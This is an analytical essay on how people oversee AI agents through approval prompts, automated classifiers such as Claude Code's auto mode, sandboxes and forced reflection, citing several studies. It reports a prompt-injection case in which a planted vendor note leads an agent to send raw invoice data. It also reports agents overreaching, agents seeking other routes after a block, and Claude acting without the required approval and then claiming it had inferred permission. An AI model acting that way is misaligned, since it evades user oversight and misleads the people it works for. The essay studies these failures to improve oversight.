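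The survey also asked each person what three permissions, drawn at random from a set, would let an app do. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, only 8 (about 3%) got them all right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. About half of the answers contained something correct, so many people had a rough idea of a permission but thought it allowed more or less than it did.

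The layout was partly at fault. The permission to dial phone numbers appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of people correctly chose "Place phone calls", but 32% chose "Charge purchases to your credit card". Felt and colleagues suspect that people read the heading and guessed the rest. People who said they had looked at permissions when they last installed an app did better, but still scored only 30% on average.

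The study also partly supports the view that people are asked too often. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings, and 3 of the 10 people who knew about the permission list but ignored it said they used to read it. A bigger font would not have made them start reading it again. But people did want to know more. In the interviews, 22 of the 25 read other users' reviews before installing an app, and 6 had at some point used reviews to find out what a permission meant or why an app requested it. The permission screen listed what the app could do but did not explain why it needed to.

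*Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020) cites a study from four years later in which only 13% of participants opened the permissions to view them. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) explains that Android has since dropped the installation screen and now asks when an app requests the sensitive data. Someone who has just pressed a camera button can at least guess why the app is requesting the camera. The same problem now appears with agents. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) draws on the Android work to compare what users read about an agent's skills with what the skills technically do.

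### A permitted action with a forbidden result

A prompt can show the exact action in plain words and still mislead. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

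The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer who checks every item on the prompt will approve the request, and the auditor will receive the data that the user wanted to hold back. The missing fact here is something the agent did several steps earlier, whereas with `make clean` it was in another file that the user could have opened.

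Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the proposed action itself. A reviewer can recognise a cumulative one only by connecting the action with earlier events.

Their remedy is an approval screen that makes the connection for the reviewer. Behind it, a monitor records each action with its real details and tracks the sources of every file. If the agent writes a new file z after reading z₁ to zₖ, and L(z) is the set of sources from which z descends, the rule is

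L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it, so `report.csv` keeps its link to the raw invoices whatever name the agent gives it. This rule errs toward including too many sources, because the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it.

In the invoice case, the reviewer needs to know whether the agent added up the raw rows or copied them. Tracing the file back to those rows is not enough to tell, since a correct file of totals would also come from them, so the screen links to the recorded steps. It also quotes the user's restriction word for word and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it shows the combined effect: the agent built this attachment from raw invoice rows, and approving would send it to the auditor. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer has to compare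 the effect with the restriction.

### The experiment with four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested this screen against three others on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one screen to make 12 decisions, six about harmless actions and six about violations, for a total of 960. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before the request.

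The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of every earlier event. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the effect of the action.

| Screen | Violations approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
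|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Approvals of violations were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent puts the difference at about 10 to 35 points. Each person made several decisions, so the true range is wider, but it probably still excludes zero.

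The gain from better organisation is much less certain. People approved 29 of 120 violations with the consequence screen and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. The difference in comprehension is similarly uncertain. The time saving of about 5 seconds per decision is a little more certain, because its interval just excludes zero.

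People probably do better with an ordinary prompt than the experiment suggests. The first two screens left out the user's original instruction, which the volunteers had not written themselves, so they had no good way to know that the auditor should receive only totals. A real user would have some memory of saying so. The third screen added both the instruction and the log, so it is unclear how much each one helped. Repeating the user's own words above the button might achieve a good part of the gain while adding very little reading time.

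Fuller screens also led people to refuse more harmless actions, 14.2% with the consequence screen compared with 8.3% with the conventional prompt. The inequality from the first section can be used to work out when the consequence screen is worth using. Suppose again that 1% of actions are wrong and that each wrong refusal wastes 5 minutes, and take the other figures from the experiment. Compared with the conventional prompt, the consequence screen takes about 17 seconds longer to answer and wastes another 17 on extra refusals, but it catches 31 more of every 100 wrong actions. It is the better choice only if a wrong action takes more than about three hours to repair. If the repair takes two hours, the conventional prompt wastes less time, though both take more time than they save.

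These figures are only illustrative, because half of the requests in the experiment were violations. People who expect one violation in a hundred requests would probably refuse fewer requests and catch fewer violations. Still, the calculation suggests keeping the full display for actions that could do serious damage rather than adding context to every prompt.

The consequence screen did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 with each. Hossain and colleagues think a single statement may be too compressed for such cases. The numbers are small, but these violations are the hardest to reconstruct from memory, so a screen that does not help people catch them leaves an important gap.

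The volunteers also had only one job, reviewing requests. Anthropic's testers were busy with coding work when they met an obviously dangerous command, and 86% of them approved it. Missing information is a poor explanation for that result, because the danger was visible in the prompt. Hossain and colleagues measured how well people judge evidence when they are paying attention to it, but a better screen can help only if people read it.

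### When more context misleads

One objection is that context takes effort to read and may persuade people without informing them. In the four-screen experiment, people found the consequence screen about as demanding as the log and much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web for the user. The system's ordinary display lists every action, with summaries and screenshots.

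In the first study, people used the system freely and found the display long and repetitive. They also missed small errors that made the result wrong. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

The second study compared three ways of condensing the record. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a checklist of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about it in a "reasonable" way. An outline of a sensible process can hide a mistake in carrying out one of its steps, so people may miss such mistakes if plans replace command prompts.

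The display in the third study combined the checklist with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant evidence. Everyone judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. When people spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with this display and 271 with the ordinary one. But their overall accuracy barely changed, with 37 of 48 judgements right (77.1%) compared with 35 of 48 (72.9%) on the ordinary display.

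The published averages imply that those two extra correct judgements came from people accepting correct answers they would otherwise have rejected. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new, but missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either. Their confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 with the old display to 4.8 with the new, on a seven-point scale. With only 12 people, all of these differences are uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

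Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the prominent green ticks may have raised users' confidence. The researchers prepared the ticks from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Hossain and colleagues' screen drew on an independent record and gave no verdict. Its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. The difference between the displays is a plausible explanation for these results, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

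Earlier research on AI advice is consistent with this view. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people do three kinds of task with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their performance, but explaining the AI's recommendations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An agent that adds "this is safe because it only clears old files" to its request might have the same effect.

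Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that this outcome is avoidable. On their account, tasks vary in how much mental effort they take, and explanations vary in how hard they are to check. People rely too heavily on the AI when checking its explanation is nearly as much work as doing the task, and an explanation that makes checking much easier can reduce this overreliance. In their experiments, such explanations did so without any added measure to force people to think harder.

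In approval prompts, the distinction is between giving a reason and giving evidence. If a prompt explains why `make clean` is safe, the user still has to open the Makefile to verify the explanation. If it lists the folders the command will delete, the user can check them in a second against what they know of the project. A long log also contains the evidence, but checking it takes so much work that most of the benefit may be lost.

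Newer studies partly fit this account. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), researchers asked people a multiple-choice question about each of ten records of real coding sessions, such as where an error had occurred. People took an average of 44 seconds per question with a visual display of the record and 99.7 seconds with the standard log of a coding agent called OpenCode. They also answered more accurately with the visual display. But the questions told them what to look for, whereas a user facing an approval prompt has to notice unaided that something is wrong.

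In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. A fuller display helps people in this position only if it includes the evidence that exposes the defect, and the designer has to know in advance what that evidence is.

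The people in the loop may also read only the summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports interviews in which developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. If the summary is wrong, they may never see the underlying evidence. Missing evidence also affected Hossain and colleagues' monitor. In a separate test on 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other 6. With incomplete records, the share of cumulative violations it flagged fell from 86% to 64%.

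In the experiment with volunteers, every statement on the consequence screen was true. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show people summaries that are wrong or incomplete and measure how many they catch.

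## The view that software should check routine actions

On this view, people are the wrong reviewers for most of an agent's actions, even when approval prompts are rare and well designed. Software should approve routine actions and block dangerous ones, leaving people to decide the few cases that need human judgment.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, made this case to The Register in 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he compared approving an agent's actions with answering alarms in an emergency room. Nurses respond to every alarm on their first day, but after weeks of false alarms they become less disciplined and eventually miss a real emergency. He said people who repeatedly approve actions start out well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

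Brandwine calls this normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. It differs from habituation because the reviewer has learned from experience that skipping the check usually does no harm.

He still wants people involved. According to Clubic, he says people at Amazon still make the decisions, but the company tries to spare them from making the same kind of decision repeatedly. Amazon bans some destructive actions outright, limits each agent's privileges, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Its logs record what each agent did and for whom, and the person who deployed an agent is responsible if it causes an outage.

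Brandwine's argument rests on analogy and on experience inside Amazon, and neither account of the interview gives measurements. After a series of outages in early 2026, Amazon began to require a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon maintained that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and blamed an engineer who had followed an agent's inaccurate advice, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The sign-off requirement is compatible with Brandwine's view, because he objects to a stream of small decisions and a sign-off is a single decision about a finished piece of work.

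Anthropic makes a similar argument, saying that developers face prompts for "dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day", often in the middle of a project. In its study of 1,053 testers, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

### Sandboxes, standing rules and automated reviewers

Users who want fewer prompts have three main options. One is a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. The agent can work inside it without asking, and the limits hold even if nobody judges an action correctly. In the first section's inequality, a sandbox lowers L, the loss from a wrong action.

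Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes sandboxes as safe but laborious. The user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also protects only what lies outside it. An agent needs write access to the project folder to compile anything, so `make clean` could still delete `src/`.

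Standing rules settle some decisions in advance. Besides allow rules, Claude Code has deny rules, which block matching commands, and ask rules, which force a prompt even when an automated reviewer handles everything else. A user can set an ask rule to require approval before the agent publishes code. Anthropic recommends deny rules for anything that must never happen. Rules are predictable, but they match a command's wording regardless of its effect.

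An automated reviewer examines each proposed action in context and decides whether to block it. It takes almost none of the user's attention, so c is nearly zero, but its catch rate depends on how well it judges. Many people combine the three approaches. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who ban the most dangerous commands in their settings and let the automated reviewer handle the rest.

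### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's automated reviewer is called auto mode. Many actions never reach it, as Anthropic's documentation explains.

| Kind of action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Matches a deny or ask rule | Claude Code blocks it or asks the user |
| Matches a narrow allow rule | It runs, with a few exceptions |
| Reads a file, or edits one in the working folder | It runs, except for edits to protected files; the first read outside the folder prompts the user |
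| Almost everything else, including most shell commands and web requests | A classifier allows or blocks it |

Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Edits in the working folder do skip the classifier, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.

The classifier is a second language model with a list of actions to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk, deploying to a live service and sending secrets to outside addresses. Its input is mainly the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward approving an action. This is a sensible precaution, given how explanations swayed people in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

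Anthropic also removes command output and the contents of files the agent reads from the classifier's input, because they could contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier usually doesn't receive the text of an existing Makefile, so it has little more information than the user does when the agent proposes `make clean`. Claude Code partly makes up for this. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, it checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. It also blocks some forced deletions when the classifier can't determine which folder they would remove.

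When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can open a list of recently blocked actions to approve one. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and users cannot change either limit.

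The user can also clear many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but the permission has to be specific. To let the agent overwrite a shared copy of the code, the user has to name the branch (the version of the code) involved; "you can force-push" is not enough. Someone who can name the branch has probably understood the decision better than someone who clicks "allow". Such approval normally covers one action, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes.

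### Error rates

Anthropic published auto mode's error rates in March 2026. In a sample of 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent went beyond what the user had asked for, it missed about nine, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for software to catch.

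Lowering one of the two error rates tends to raise the other. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at more length about anything it has flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach. If one action in a hundred is overreach, then over 1,000 actions the second stage prevents about 80 wrong blocks and lets through about one more case of overreach. A wrong block typically just makes the agent retry, so the second stage looks worthwhile only if the extra overreach is easy to repair and doesn't destroy something irreplaceable.

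In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. Such mistakes count against the view that software should do the checking, because a person's main advantage as a reviewer is knowing what they wanted. Software that is good at detecting danger can still need the user's confirmation.

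In March, Anthropic considered auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The figures above describe an early version. By September the classifier ran on a newer model, but Anthropic gave no new result for the 52 cases in its August announcement.

The announcement reports a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that wrote synthetic attacks for the classifier to catch. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about what it was protecting. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

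### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had allowed use of their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for something easily reversed such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

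At a severity of 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers real work and harm that actually occurred.

However, these are rates among flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of each mode's sessions its system flagged. If people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions, the published percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would have a lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions, even though more of its sessions ended in serious harm.

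People also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional. Some customers use it for ordinary work but check actions by hand when an agent can affect live systems. Vorwerck quotes one, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who says he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious damage, so they would have a higher rate of such damage even if both kinds of review were equally good. Auto mode sessions can last longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and may bias the comparison in the other direction.

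The grading is also uncertain because the grader had to decide whether the user had asked for the harmful action, which the classifier most often got wrong in March. If the grader and the classifier, both language models, make the same mistake about consent, the grader will wrongly count some harmful actions that the classifier let through as requested, which would make auto mode look better than it is. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions or any check of the grades against human judgement, so readers cannot tell how precise the percentages are.

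The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than ordinary manual approval, but it can't show that switching to auto mode would more than halve a given user's risk.

### The change of default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as an optional research preview for customers on the Team plan. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

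Before August, users had to choose to hand approvals to software. Software now handles them by default for most users on those plans, who can take them back at any time with a keyboard shortcut or a menu. Enterprise customers and people who pay through Anthropic's API still started in manual mode in late September, although Anthropic had hoped to change that within about a month.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. All the evidence it gave came from Claude Code. The results may not carry over to other kinds of work, because coding projects usually keep a history from which people can restore earlier versions, while an email can't be unsent.

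### Objections and replies

In August, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that auto mode failed to block 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own tester study. He agrees that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, and he thinks auto mode is the better solution. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, particularly on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic had cited an outside evaluation in which none of 720 such attempts succeeded against its current models in auto mode.

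Willison would rather keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm. The disagreement is partly about what to rely on when a check fails. A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands leaves the full loss L from each command it misses, whereas a sandbox limits the loss even from commands that nobody thought to block. Anthropic replies that sandboxes take too much upkeep for many users, but it recommends adding one to auto mode for extra protection.

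A second objection concerns control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The proposed systems tended to be designed to require little work from the user, give rules a precise formal meaning, and enforce them the same way every time, but none achieved all three. The commercial agents often made people choose between frequent prompts and a language-model reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

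Michael and Roesner's clearest example is the ordinary Claude chatbot. With a permission set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes acted without asking the user or telling them that software had approved the action. In one case it created an email draft and, when asked why, claimed to have inferred permission from the request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require Claude to ask them each time. Codex, by contrast, had a separate setting for automated review, off by default, but that setting applied to every tool in a session at once.

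They did not test Claude Code's auto mode, but they discuss it as another instance of the same choice and note that users can turn it off freely. Users can also write rules for its classifier in plain language and print the built-in ones, which answers part of the complaint. But users see little of the classifier's reasoning. In September, the reason given for a block was usually just a fixed phrase stating that the classifier had blocked the action. According to later documentation, the reason usually includes the rule's name, such as "Data Exfiltration", but not an explanation of why the rule applies.

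A bare label may also give the agent too little information. The Next Web reports Brandwine's observation that an agent denied permission to delete a database looks for another way to reach the same goal. Amazon got much better results when it told the agent why the action was off limits, for example because it would disrupt a live service. Claude Code instructs a blocked agent to find a safer approach and respect the boundary, but a fuller reason would probably help both the agent and the person who later reads the list.

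That list records only the actions that the classifier blocked, so users who check it can find wrong refusals but not wrong approvals. Its usefulness also depends on alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. At the March error rates, about two-thirds of blocks would be correct if one action in a hundred were overreach, but only about one in six would be if overreach were one in a thousand. In the second case, users would mostly find false alarms and might reasonably stop reading the list.

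Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is hard to follow because the user has to recognise a high-stakes task before the agent starts it. An ask rule is more reliable than remembering to switch modes, as long as the user can predict which commands will matter. The law may also require some human review. Clubic notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, with no exception for fast or repetitive tasks.

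### Whether users understand more

Vorwerck reports that with auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic says that its business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. None of Anthropic's published figures measures whether users know more about what the agent did, so the effect on understanding can only be inferred.

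Having software check routine actions may improve human oversight somewhat. A person who no longer approves every command has time to read the plan beforehand or the result afterwards, and both are easier to judge than a line of shell code. Garner Health, another customer in Vorwerck's account, lets its agents work alone on routine steps but has them stop when they need context that they can't find and only a person can provide.

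But auto mode also encourages the agent to work without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. These questions are often the most useful requests an agent makes, because the answers establish what the user wants before anything goes wrong. If the agent asks fewer of them, the result may be safe but not what the user wanted.

People may also lose track of the work. One Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. If repeated blocks bring the prompts back during a session like that, he has to judge an action after hours of work he hasn't followed. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so many of these prompts will probably be about harmless actions too.

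Much therefore depends on whether anyone reviews the finished work. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that half of developers say they don't bother to check AI-generated code, because it takes longer than checking a colleague's. This review can also be partly automated with Claude Ship, which Anthropic released in test form in November 2026. It can review pull requests, approve routine ones under a policy the team writes, and send riskier changes to a person. Anthropic warns that it may miss bugs and security problems, and advises most customers to start by letting it observe. A team that uses both products could deploy a routine change without anyone reading the commands or the code.

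Anthropic has kept more of the prompts in Claude Duet, an agent that works on people's connected accounts while they are away. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that Duet asks before making payments, deleting information or sending potentially sensitive messages. A separate automated check compares each action with what the user intended. The prompt shows the action, its destination and its content, which is more than a raw command shows. These actions are also easier to explain than shell commands, since most people can judge a payment by its amount and recipient.

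## The view that people should keep deciding, with more effort

Supporters of this view argue that people should keep making the important decisions, think harder about each one, and do enough of the work themselves to judge it well. If software handles the routine actions, people are left with the decisions it can't make, which tend to be the hardest. Supporters doubt that people will be ready for these decisions, because someone who has let an agent do the work for months has had little practice at it and may know little about what the agent has just done.

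### Skills that fade with disuse

The argument is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. She argued that automating the easy parts of the operator's job can make the remaining parts harder.

An experienced operator can change a plant's output with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching the controls may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to see how the plant was behaving,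 but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Emergencies demand more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator.

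There is some evidence of a similar problem with coding agents. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Learning less is different from an expert losing a skill, but either would leave a person less able to judge an agent's work.

Bainbridge's argument is a poor defence of routine approval prompts, though. Clicking "allow" on `make clean` fifty times doesn't give a programmer practice at reading a Makefile. To keep that skill, they have to write and repair some code without the agent.

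### Stating reasons before approving

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation weakens the attention and judgement that oversight needs. Ghosh said that the human becomes a biological tool for giving consent, according to Kopalnia Wiedzy, a Polish science news site.

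One of their proposals is the reasoning probe, a short question that the user answers at a high-stakes moment, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For `make clean`, an honest answer would be the assumption that "clean" removes only the results of earlier builds. Writing this down shows the user what to check.

They also recommend pre-commitment, where people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't sway them. Another design lets the user choose whether and when to see the AI's suggestion. With action gating, the agent can't take a consequential action until the user has explicitly verified it, and the agent may offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

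Mitchell and colleagues would require this much effort only for some actions. They would let an agent take others without approval, have software check anything that needs no judgement, and group related changes for review. Much of this agrees with the case for automated checking, but they want the people who remain responsible to take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly work without AI. They would also choose a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the approval. A hospital or a bank might manage that, but a developer working alone couldn't, because they are both the user and the overseer.

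Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to detect fading attention. An organisation could track whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much, or plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people are judged by it. Another reason for caution comes from Bainbridge, who thought it would be a mistake to raise a system's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

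Careless approval may also affect how future agents behave, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If tired people approve quickly, and developers count each approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

Their paper argues a position without reporting new experiments, and some of its evidence is weak. For example, it cites a blog post and an anonymous Reddit thread to show that people struggle to stay attentive to agents. Controlled experiments on AI advice are a better test of whether designers can make people think harder.

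### An experiment in forced reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and pushes the person to analyse the decision. Doctors use steps such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such steps in AI-assisted decisions with 199 people recruited through an online work site.

Participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

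Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one also showed how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then revise it. Some participants worked without AI. Each person tried two designs, and the researchers compared the ordinary designs as a group with the forcing designs.

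| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
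| "I trust this AI's suggestions" (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing designs reduced the share of people who picked the AI's wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points. But people using these designs still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. The designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with the forcing designs and 30% with the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

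Across all meals, forced reflection did not make people more accurate. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and roughly 67% with the forcing designs. This suggests that thinking harder also led people to reject some good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and at that rate the losses roughly cancelled the gains. If it had been wrong on only 1%, the same figures imply that forced reflection would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly five percentage points.

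For approvals, that loss may be acceptable, since letting a harmful action through usually does more damage than refusing a harmless one. The first section's inequality can be used to estimate when forced reflection is worth the time. Suppose a reasoning probe raises the catch rate by the same 16 points, 1% of actions are wrong, and a wrong one takes 120 minutes to repair. The probe then saves 0.01 × 0.16 × 120 = 0.19 minutes of repair per request, or about 12 seconds, so a 30-second wait would take more time than it saved. If a wrong action destroyed a 40-hour week of work, the probe would save nearly four minutes per request, enough time for a written answer. The calculation leaves out extra wrong refusals, but it supports Mitchell and colleagues' decision to keep probes for high-stakes moments.

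Forced reflection may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who scored high made the best complete decision 11% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 2% with the ordinary ones. The others improved from 3% to 6%, not a statistically significant change. But both groups got much better at picking the right ingredient, so the evidence that the designs help keen thinkers more is mixed.

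### Thinking ahead

A system can also ask people for more thought by having them set limits before the agent starts, when they have time to think and no proposed action to sway them. Yan's experiment on supervising agents, as Salerno and colleagues describe it, compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and policies that users wrote about the consequences they would allow. The users' policies blocked less overreach than either alternative.

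The reason may be that participants set most of their rules to "ask". That postponed the decision until the agent made its request, when people approved most of the overreach. The effort of writing a policy is wasted if the policy mainly produces more prompts. The result might have been different if participants had been required to either allow or forbid each consequence, although some choices depend on details people can't know in advance.

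### Better decisions and satisfied users

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The ratings in the table show a milder trade-off. People found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system were too small to rule out chance. People using the forcing designs also rated the task as no more difficult than people using the ordinary designs did.

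The case for a trade-off therefore rests mainly on correlations. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But people who trust easily may follow bad advice whatever the design, so the correlations don't show that a design has to annoy people to work.

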